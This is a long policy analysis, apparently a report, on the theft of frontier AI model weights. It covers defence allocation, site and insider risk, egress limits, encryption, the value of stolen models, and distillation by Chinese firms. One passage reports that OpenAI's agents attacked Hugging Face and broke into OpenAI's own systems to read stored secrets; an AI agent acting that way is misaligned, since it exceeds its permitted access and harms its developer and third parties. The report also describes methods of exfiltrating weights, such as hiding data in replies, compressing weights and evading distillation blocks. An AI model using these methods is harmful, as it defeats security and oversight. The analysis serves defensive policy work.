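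The older models were designed for physical attacks such as bombings, and several of their assumptions fit model weights badly. A terrorist who has destroyed one bridge can do further damage by destroying another, but a thief who has copied one of five equally good AI models gains little from the other four. A formula that adds up the value of every theft therefore overstates the harm. Clark and Konrad's model avoids this mistake because the attacker wins the same prize for one success as for five.

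A thief can also use a free published model instead of stealing one. If such a model is worth 3 to the thief in Powell's example, the three closed models offer improvements of only 7, 3 and 1. The same 0.8 of protection should then be divided 0.64, 0.16 and 0, and the thief's best gain falls to 2.52. Better free models therefore shift the best defence towards the leading developer, as long as it stays ahead of them.

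The most problematic assumption for model theft is that the attacker attacks only once. Bier justifies it by saying that an attack might exhaust the attacker's resources or expose the attacker. A bombing often does, but a state may lose little from a failed attempt to copy files and can try another developer the next month.

Suppose a thief makes one attempt at each of Powell's three developers and keeps the best model it obtains. Under his division, the thief has a 45% chance of getting the best model and a 75% chance of getting the second, and it can always take the third. Its average gain is about 7.5 instead of 4.5. The government's best choice is now to put all 0.8 of its defence on the best model, which lowers the average gain to 6.8. The thief then gets the second model whenever it fails to get the best one, so this choice limits the damage but cannot prevent a serious theft.

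If the five developers in the other example had equally good models, concentrating the defences on one of them would be useless against such a thief, because the other four would be just as valuable. The government would have to protect all five or reduce their number. With the unequal models worth 10, 6 and 4, a merged project that received the full 0.8 would be the worse choice only if it were worth more than 34 to the thief, instead of 22.5.

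## One developer with many copies: data centres, cloud hosts, partners and staff

In the last examples, the merged project was a single target with one level of protection. A real project would have its weights in many places, because a developer needs a full copy wherever it trains, studies or runs the model. The hypothetical merger that left a country with 34 copies is therefore plausible.

### From the training cluster to other people's buildings

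The first copies exist before the model is finished. Training takes weeks or months, and the machines save the weights at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the work. A late saved version may be almost as good as the final one. Developers also make backups. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) mentions backups and development environments as possible targets.

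The weights then move to research machines. Thiergart and colleagues list the work that needs direct access to them, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research (studying a model's internals to learn how it works). Several teams may do this work at once, each with its own chips.

Serving customers spreads the weights much further, because developers rent many of the data centres they use. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the company has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. It will also spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of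 catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also reports a contract with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion that runs into 2029.

That makes six outside companies. The contracts do not show how many sites hold Claude's weights, and some of the machines may only run experiments on smaller models. But a data centre needs the weights to run Claude, and customers can already use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, which last seven to ten years. If it later wanted fewer copies, it would have to find other uses for some of the machines.

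Anthropic rents computers from two rivals, Google and SpaceXAI, which develop their own frontier models. NDTV Profit reports that the prospectus warns investors about cloud providers with competing models, though the warning concerns prices and access to capacity, not theft.

A cloud company that only rents out computers has no right to use the weights stored on them, but a partner with a licence may run the model for its own products. Microsoft has such rights to OpenAI's models, and the two companies announced in October 2025 that these would last until 2032. A partner that keeps full copies under such a licence is a separate holder of the weights.

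Developers try to control the risk of theft from partners by contract. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the defences introduced with Claude Opus 4, the company requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security, including code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and tests by hired hackers. But a developer knows less about a partner's staff and buildings than about its own, and it may learn of a gap only after a theft.

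Some sites are abroad. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would take part in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first phase due to open in 2026. Such a site needs the weights of OpenAI's best models to run them, and the host government has power over the building, the electricity supply and many of the staff.

Governments and large customers sometimes want to run a model on their own premises because their data must stay there. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Google announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres, even without an internet connection. The weights are probably harder to steal from a weapons laboratory than from the developer, but easier to steal from an ordinary company's server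 room.

### The arithmetic of sites

Suppose a sole developer trains its model at one site, studies it at two, and serves customers from 15 rented sites at home and three abroad. A partner runs the model at five more sites, and four government or corporate customers have it on their premises. If each of these 30 sites has an independent 1% chance of losing the weights within a year, the chance of at least one theft is 26%. Under the same assumptions, the chance is 9.6% for five developers that each keep their weights at two sites.

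The sole developer could match the five only by cutting the risk at each site to about a third of 1%. Its larger budget might allow this at its own sites, especially as it pays the fixed costs of security only once. But the rented and licensed sites belong to others, who have their own budgets and priorities.

One badly protected site can add more risk than many well-protected ones. If one partner site among the 30 has a 10% risk of theft and the others 1% each, the chance of at least one theft rises to 32.8%. Closing that site lowers it to 25.3%, about the same as closing ten of the others would (25.6%). RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

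Each site also has staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi, and its hosts and partners have many more. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus mentions applicants who use false identities to get hired and outsiders who pressure employees to share data. Forethought's point about size applies here, because a merged developer that hires more people and opens more buildings gains access paths even though it is one organisation.

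AI agents that work inside a developer are another access path. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's August 2026 report on the attack found that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored secrets.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

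The most direct defence is to keep fewer copies. This need not slow replies much, because a signal crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second, while a model may take many seconds to write a long answer. Capacity is a harder problem, because one site rarely has enough power and chips to serve all of a popular model's customers. Some customers also insist that their data stay in their own country, and a breakdown at one of two sites disrupts far more of the service than a breakdown at one of 30.

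The SL5 draft hampers training more than serving because it requires large transfers between weight enclaves to be carried on disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, training in which sites exchange results this way once a day. Developers whose training methods need constant communication between chips would have to do all their training in one building.

Keeping fewer copies doesn't secure a model if the developer has lost track of one. An old backup or a version saved partway through training can sit on a forgotten machine for years, and it will still be there after the developer closes the sites it knows about.

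Reducing the number of people with access works in a similar way, and it works much better combined with a rule that two people must act together. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission is temporary.

Suppose again that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of working for a spy service. The table shows the chance that a developer has enough such people to steal the weights.

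| People with access | One person can copy the weights | Two people must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Cutting the number of people from 100 to 20 reduces the risk about fivefold, and the two-person rule alone reduces it about twentyfold. The real gain from the two-person rule is smaller because a spy service that has recruited one employee may use that person to find another, and a single spy may persuade an honest colleague to approve a request.

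Restricting access slows research because researchers must wait for approval, and if only 20 people have access, the others must ask one of them to run their experiments. RAND expects such restrictions to reduce productivity and convenience much more at SL4 than at lower security levels.

Anthropic's rules of May 2025 also had a large gap. They were meant to stop insiders without access to the systems that process the weights, but did not cover staff who had such access or could request it, or state attackers that specifically targeted the company. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these staff too, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences would stop them. It said it would keep improving its protection against them as it prepared for higher security levels.

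Emergency accounts are another weak point. RAND's interviewees said that even well-defended organisations often give a few people in technical operations or the legal department special access, sometimes to all the encryption keys. Some of these departments know little about security, and an attacker who takes over such an account gets past many layers of defence at once. RAND's SL5 measures include a ban on backup ways to recover keys, so a developer that lost a key could also lose its data.

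### Interfaces and encryption

Most people who use a model never need to read its weights. A customer needs only answers, and an engineer testing the model's accuracy needs only the results. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that accepts a limited set of requests and has no command for copying the weights. RAND thinks such interfaces could ease the dispute over how many people should have access, because someone who can only query the model is much less dangerous than someone who can read the weights.

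Researchers who study or modify the weights bear most of the cost, because they lose the freedom to write and run code interactively.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might still extract the weights through a restricted interface by combining several permitted operations. Today's chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A developer could allow only a fixed set of programs that experts have checked separately and in combination, but this makes the system more complicated to run.

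Encryption during use is the one defence aimed at the host itself. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and a rented computer is in the host's building, under the control of the host's staff. If the chip decrypts the weights only inside itself, the host can house and power the machine without being able to read them, so a rented site adds much less risk.

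In 2024 RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the right next step, but judged the technology not yet ready for regular use. The weaknesses that the SL5 draft found in Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026 matter most at rented sites, because the host controls the main processor and has physical access to the chips.

Encryption slows a chip somewhat because the chip must encrypt everything it sends out and decrypt everything it takes in. Calculations inside the chip can run at their usual speed. A small model that fits on one chip would therefore slow down only a little, while a frontier model spread over dozens of chips that constantly exchange data would probably slow down more.

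### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data are a safeguard in case other defences fail. A thief who has reached the weights must still move them out, and a slow connection gives the owner time to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025 and called them preliminary. It wants to lower them until even a thief who controlled much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights out undetected. The limits have already helped by forcing the company to find out which data leaves its systems and why.

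At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over nine days to copy out, so a limit at that speed does not protect against an intruder who stays hidden for years.

The same limit allows only 108 gigabytes of legitimate data out a day. Rinberg and colleagues write that companies serving AI models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A busy site would have to turn customers away or accept a higher limit. A site producing images or video would reach the limit much sooner than one producing text.

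Having many sites also weakens the limit on outgoing data. A thief who controlled all 30 of the sole developer's sites could take a thirtieth of the weight file from each and have all of it in about seven and a half hours. Breaking into 30 sites separately is hard, but a flaw in the system that manages them might give access to all of them at once. The developer needs a limit on the total data leaving all its sites, some of which belong to other companies. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that a thief can compress the weights before sending them, so a limit based on the full size of the file delays the theft less than it seems to.

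Thieves can also hide the weights in the model's ordinary replies. An attacker who controls the server can slightly change the wording so that each reply carries a few bits of the weights without readers noticing. Limits on outgoing data cannot block this completely, because the replies still have to be sent.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a way to check a model's replies for hidden data. A model chooses each word partly at random, using numbers that the computer generates from a starting value it can record. A separate, trusted machine runs the model on the same question with the same starting value and compares the results. An honest reply should match except for small differences that arise because computers round numbers differently. A thief can hide data only within those differences.

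They tested the check on four open-weight models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, a thief who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry stolen weights. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a site that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. With the 10-megabit limit as well, it would take about five years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

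The check takes fairly little computing, because a computer can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. But Rinberg and colleagues tried it only on models far smaller than those at the frontier, and it offers no protection if the model, working as intended, reveals its weights. The checking machine also needs the weights, so each site with its own checker holds an extra copy. Rinberg and colleagues propose isolating that machine and giving it different hardware and software from the server it checks.

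### Whether developers or copies matter more

Some weaknesses belong to a whole company. A flaw in its login system, for example, may open every site it has. Others belong to one site, such as a bribed guard or a careless partner. Let c be the risk from company-wide weaknesses and s the extra risk from each site. With m developers and N sites in total, and independent risks, the chance of at least one theft is

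1 − (1 − c)^m × (1 − s)^N

This puts Forethought's point about attack surface into numbers. The table uses invented values for c and s, and assumes that attackers try equally hard in every case.

| Company-wide risk, risk per site | Five developers, 30 sites | Five developers, 10 sites | One developer, 30 sites | One developer, 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 1% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 9.6% |
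| 5%, 1% | 42.8% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 14.1% |
| 5%, 0.2% | 27.1% | 24.2% | 10.5% | 6.9% |

If all the risk comes from individual sites, merging developers achieves nothing and only closing sites helps. If each site adds very little risk, a merger achieves far more than closing 20 sites. In the middle case, where each developer has a company-wide risk of 5% and each site adds 1%, merging five developers reduces risk almost exactly as much as closing 20 sites. The merger removes four company-wide risks, each about as bad as the risk from five sites. Its whole benefit would be lost if the merged developer expanded from ten sites to 30.

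The value of s depends mainly on whether hosts and partners can read the weights. With strong encryption during use and good interfaces, a rented data centre would add little risk, and the number of developers would matter more than the number of copies. As long as protection depends partly on the host's processor, the number of copies matters a great deal, probably most against states. A criminal gang usually comes in over the internet, where a company-wide flaw is most useful, but an intelligence service can also recruit a technician, tamper with a delivery or put pressure on a foreign landlord. Each of those methods is easier when there are more sites to choose from.

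A merger would not necessarily reduce the number of sites. A merged developer that kept all five companies' customers would need roughly as much computing capacity as they did, and so a similar number of data centres. It could cut the number only by giving up customers, building much larger sites or keeping its best model for internal use. Governments could also limit copies without a merger. In the middle row, requiring five separate developers to close two thirds of their sites reduces the risk from 42.8% to 30%, almost as much as merging them and leaving every site open.

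## What a thief gains from one stolen model

A thief who copies a frontier model gets the same file whether its owner kept it at two sites or 30. The file's value depends on which models the thief could already run. A foreign laboratory three weeks away from finishing an equally good model would gain little, while one two years behind could use the stolen model for a long time before its own work caught up.

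### The advantage over the next best model

One way to define the gain is the stolen model's advantage over the best model the thief could otherwise use, added up over the time it lasts. The alternative might be the thief's own model, a free one or a commercial service.

Suppose the best models improve by r points a month on some scale, and the thief is g months behind them. On the day of the theft, the stolen model is r × g points better than the thief's alternative. The stolen file stays as it is while the alternative improves, so the advantage shrinks by r points a month and disappears after g months. On a graph this makes a triangle r × g high and g wide, with an area of

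r × g² / 2

The unit is the point-month, an advantage of one point for one month.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a suitable scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year. An earlier estimate of about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, is easier to calculate with and changes the results by only about 7%.

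At 1.25 points a month, a thief four months behind starts with an advantage of 5 points and gains 10 point-months in total. A thief 12 months behind starts with 15 points and gains 90 point-months. Tripling the gap makes the theft nine times as valuable, because the thief gets a bigger advantage and keeps it for longer.

These figures are illustrative, and the formula leaves out a good deal. For example, the thief may improve more slowly than the leaders. If it improves half as fast, the stolen model stays ahead of the thief's own models for twice as long, which doubles the gain. Published lags miss this effect because they usually measure how long ago the leaders were at the thief's current level, not how long the thief will take to reach the leaders' current level.

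The stolen model could also speed up the thief's own research. If it raised the thief's progress from 1.25 to 1.5 points a month for four months, the thief's next model would be one point better than otherwise. If the faster progress lasted 12 months, the gain would be three points, and the thief would keep it after the stolen model was obsolete. The thief could also improve the stolen model by training it further.

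A thief who keeps access to the developer's systems gains more than one who gets in once. If the developer leads by four months, copying every new model as it is released would keep the thief 5 points ahead of where its own work would put it. That adds up to 60 point-months a year, compared with 10 from a single theft. If the developer leads by 12 months, the totals would be 180 and 90. Finding and removing the intruder after the first theft would therefore cut the thief's gain by 50 point-months a year in the first case and 90 in the second.

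Finally, some gains in a model's average test score may matter more than others. A model that has just become able to break into well-defended networks may score only slightly higher on average across many tests, but be far more useful to a criminal.

### One leader or several near-equals

A merger does not by itself change g. If the merged developer is no further ahead of the thief than the separate developers were, a stolen copy gives the thief as much as it would have before the merger. The table uses the same rate of 1.25 points a month and assumes that any second theft follows immediately.

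| Arrangement | First theft | What a second theft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers, thief 4 months behind | 10 | 0 |
| Same, but the thief first takes a model half a month behind the best | 7.7 | 2.3 at most |
| One leader 12 months ahead of the thief and four developers 4 months ahead; a follower loses its model first | 10 | 80 if the leader is next |
| Merged developer 4 months ahead of the thief | 10 | No second holder |
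| Merged developer 12 months ahead of the thief | 90 | No second holder |

When several developers have models of nearly equal capability, a thief gets most of the value from the first one stolen, so protecting the rest after that achieves little. If one developer is clearly ahead, protecting its model is still worthwhile after a thief has stolen a follower's.

Combining the table with the earlier risks gives the expected loss for each arrangement. Five developers with an independent 5% risk each have a 22.6% chance of at least one theft, so they would lose about 2.3 point-months a year on average if the thief is four months behind. A merged developer with a 5% risk and the same four-month lead would lose 0.5. With a 12-month lead it would lose 4.5, about twice as much as the five. The expected losses are equal when the merged developer's lead is about 8.5 months. If the state also attacked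 harder as the prize grew, as the contest formula predicts, the merger would become the worse choice at a shorter lead.

It is unclear whether a merger would lengthen the lead that much. Forethought weighs the speed-up from pooled chips against the slowdown from more bureaucracy and less innovation. It also suggests that China might try to slow a centralised American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the slowdowns outweigh the speed-up, a merger would shorten the lead and a theft would be worth less than before.

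### How far behind thieves are now

A thief with no model of its own could use the best free one instead of stealing. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. These figures don't fit the long-run trend, on which four months should be worth about 5 points. If the gap is 8 points and closes at 1.25 points a month, it lasts 6.4 months and a theft is worth 25.6 point-months, instead of 10 for a 5-point gap that closes in four months.

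Lags are hard to measure partly because models improve in jumps, with each release. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 notes that a lagging model usually scores between two earlier leading ones, so the measured lag depends on which one the analyst picks for comparison. The post favors fitting smooth lines through the scores and measuring the distance between the lines.

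China's alternative to a stolen model is the best Chinese model, free or closed. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for a single model. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. Its method is more trustworthy, although the agency is part of a government with an interest in the answer.

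| Comparison | Lag in months | Gain from one theft in point-months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 | 2.5 |
| Open-weight models in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 10 |
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | 8 | 40 |

Two analyses from autumn 2026 disagree about whether the US lead over China is shrinking. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found the top Chinese models only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the lag will grow from three to six months to as much as nine, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips and its developers are making their models harder to copy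 through their answers. The 3% gap is hard to convert into months, since models of quite different ability can get similar scores near the top of a test.

China's lag in the most dangerous abilities may be longer than general benchmark scores suggest. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several key benchmarks.

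Government testers compared the models on cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave each model 41 known flaws in a web browser's software to exploit. The strongest American models, tested without their safeguards, gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. The results are preliminary and the browser test is small, but a thief would have gained abilities from the American weights that no free model had.

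Britain's AI Security Institute regularly measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities in October 2026, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

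All these lags compare released models, but a thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased one. If China is seven months behind the best public model and a developer's internal model is three months further ahead, the gain from stealing it is 62.5 point-months, twice the figure in the table.

### What a thief can run

A state that steals a model may not have enough chips to use it on the scale its owner does. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If China stole an American model and both countries ran the same model on all their chips, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies.

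The chips are also weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of fast memory, half as much as Nvidia's Rubin R200, and can read it only about a fifth as fast. A model the size of Kimi K2, at 958 gigabytes, would need at least seven of the Huawei chips to hold its weights, compared with four of Nvidia's. It would also generate text more slowly on the Huawei chips, because a chip must read weights from memory to produce each word.

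A thief can rent chips instead. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. A thief could carry stolen weights to a rented data centre just as easily, since they would fit on one drive. What a thief can do with a stolen model therefore also depends on the rules about who may rent chips and on how carefully hosts check their customers.

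Scarce chips also make theft more attractive by lengthening China's lag. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but it is only about six and a half months behind, largely because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. If American developers completely stopped them from doing this and the lag doubled, the gain from one theft would rise from about 26 point-months to 106.

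Stealing a model's weights spares a thief both the final training run and the experiments that led to it, though the thief still has to run its own experiments to build the next model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on training their final models. According to the same newsletter, developers with the most chips could pull further ahead in the next few years, because they can run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. A thief short of chips would get less of that benefit from the same weights.

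A criminal group needs far less computing power than a state. At list prices, one attempt by a leading closed model at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 in 2026. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The group would still need to find machines big enough to run a stolen frontier model, but it would need them for days rather than years.

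### States, criminals and public leaks

A rival state mostly gains what the formula describes. It catches up to the leader's best model, then falls behind again over the following months unless it can copy the next one. The victim loses time that it might have used to slow down and make its next model safer.

Forethought observes that good security effectively lengthens a country's lead, because theft is less likely to shorten it. Suppose a theft wipes out the lead completely. A merged project that is 12 months ahead but has a 50% chance of losing its weights has an expected lead of six months. Separate companies that are seven months ahead, with a 10% chance of losing the best model among them, have an expected lead of 6.3 months. A merger that speeds up a country's progress without making its weights safer may therefore add very little to its expected lead.

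A criminal group wants a tool that will do what commercial services refuse to do, and cares little about parity. It can already get a weaker one for free. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3 attempted the attacks it was tested on despite its safeguards. A gang that steals a closed model therefore gains the extra ability, without the commercial version's monitoring and account bans.

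This gain probably grows more slowly than g². If a new model is the first that can break into a typical hospital network unaided, a gang that steals it on the day it is finished can attack hospitals this way g months before free models can. Tripling g gives the gang three times as long to attack, not nine times.

Merging American companies would not change the best free models the gang could use instead of a stolen one, because those are Chinese. The gang would gain more from a theft only if the merged company improved its models faster, or if the merger included a company that would otherwise have published its own weights. The merger would still leave the gang fewer companies to steal from.

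If a stolen model is leaked publicly, the total gain is the sum of what everyone can do with it. Some of that gain is good, because researchers could study the model, small companies could build on it, and defenders could test their systems with it. But AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or improve the safeguards. A leaked frontier model would at first be useful mainly to organisations with powerful hardware. Home users would wait longer for similar capability, though Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best ones within about a year.

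Concentration affects how many people could leak a model and how much a leak would improve the free models. With five equal developers, staff at any of the five might release the weights, and a leak would raise the free models by the full gap, which is 5 points if they are four months behind. A leak from a sole leader 12 months ahead could raise them by 15 points in a day, three quarters of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took developers 14 months.

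Society might also be less ready for a leak from a single leading project. Forethought expects such a project to have less reason to sell its most advanced systems, because it would have no competitor to keep up with. Banks, hospitals and software makers might then have no experience with the model when attackers get it.

### Keeping models in few hands or preparing for their spread

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups, much as they guard nuclear material. They want states to track AI chips, and developers to protect their model weights. They mainly fear technology that favours the attacker. A small group with a capable model might design a disease faster than anyone could make a vaccine, and it would need to succeed only once. Their position does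 not require a single national project, which they think would provoke rivals into sabotaging it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They doubt that governments can confine it, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and matching any given model keeps getting cheaper. They would prioritise resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology. For example, they would rely more on mail filters and browser warnings to stop fraudulent emails than on models refusing to write them, because a model cannot determine how someone will use the text.

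They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all.

The measured lags support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about confinement. Even when developers keep a capability secret for its whole useful life, it appears in free models some four to eight months later. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that a delay is valuable if the harm is large enough, and that governments could lengthen it by controlling chips and discouraging the release of dangerous weights. But lengthening the delay depends on Chinese developers, who publish most of the best free models.

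The evidence is mixed on whether the spread of models helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Epoch's Firefox result supports him, since the attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers.

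For cyberattacks, AISI treats the lag of free models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. A thief who copies the weights on the day the model is finished takes that time away. Resilience is therefore a reason to guard weights well, at least for the first months, and to give defenders early access through an interface. A few months help much less against engineered diseases, because new vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation take years. For these, Hendrycks et al. have the stronger case for keeping a dangerous model out of reach altogether, if anyone can do it.

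The warning about single points of failure applies more directly to breakdowns, hidden flaws and sabotage than to theft, since a model keeps working for its customers after it is stolen. But a country that had only one developer, relied on secrecy alone and made no preparations outside that developer would have no other defense once the weights were stolen.

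## Ways to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights

A rival can gain many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. It can distil a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, or learn the developer's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods used to build the model. The more a rival gains in these ways, the less it helps to guard the weights, whether one developer holds them or several do.

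### How one model trains another

A developer that wants to distil a model usually starts with one of its own, already trained on a large body of text. It sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions, records the answers, and adjusts its own model's weights until that model (the student) tends to give similar answers. The developer chooses which skills to copy by choosing the questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes this as a cheap way to move skills from large models to small ones. AI companies routinely do it with their own models.

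Besides using a teacher's answers, developers use stronger models to invent practice problems, clean training data and grade a student's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. Almost any program can check a sum, but judging whether a student has correctly converted a large piece of software to another programming language takes a very capable model. The teacher's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers, is especially valuable because it contains information that the answer leaves out, so many American developers hide it.

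Caps on outgoing data, two-person rules and isolated buildings protect a model's weights, but a company that sells access to the model must still send its answers to customers.

### The advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official accusation comes from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They also allege that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly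 used.

The companies allegedly reach the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and services that forward requests to many models and hide who sent them. They also use grey-market resellers called transfer stations to get around the American companies' limits on Chinese customers. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a developer blocks one route, their software switches to another.

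The agencies claim that all this greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, but their summary does not quantify either saving. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's own report had already said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. They also cite an outside estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

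The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the discrepancy is still a reason to be cautious about the rest of the list.

### The companies' own figures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gave exchange counts for three companies and said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more in a letter to a US Senate committee, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the first three companies' 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The last column below scales his range to each company's exchange count, assuming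 all exchanges were equally long.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120 to 330 billion |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 270 to 730 billion |

CNAS compares Lambert's total with the set of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of the total would be far larger. But MiniMax's share was roughly 20 to 50 times the size of the R1 set, while DeepSeek's was smaller than that set. The public figures therefore support the claim of enormous extraction much better for MiniMax and Alibaba than for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may also have used routes that Anthropic did not detect.

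Distillation on this scale is cheap. At RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 400 billion tokens would cost at most $2 million. Newer models and retail prices may be more expensive, but even ten times that amount is small compared with the cost of a large training run today, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI's figures are smaller and concern hidden reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July. OpenAI logged about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but did not disclose how many requests succeeded. It had earlier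 told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and hid their access behind other companies' routers, according to Just Security.

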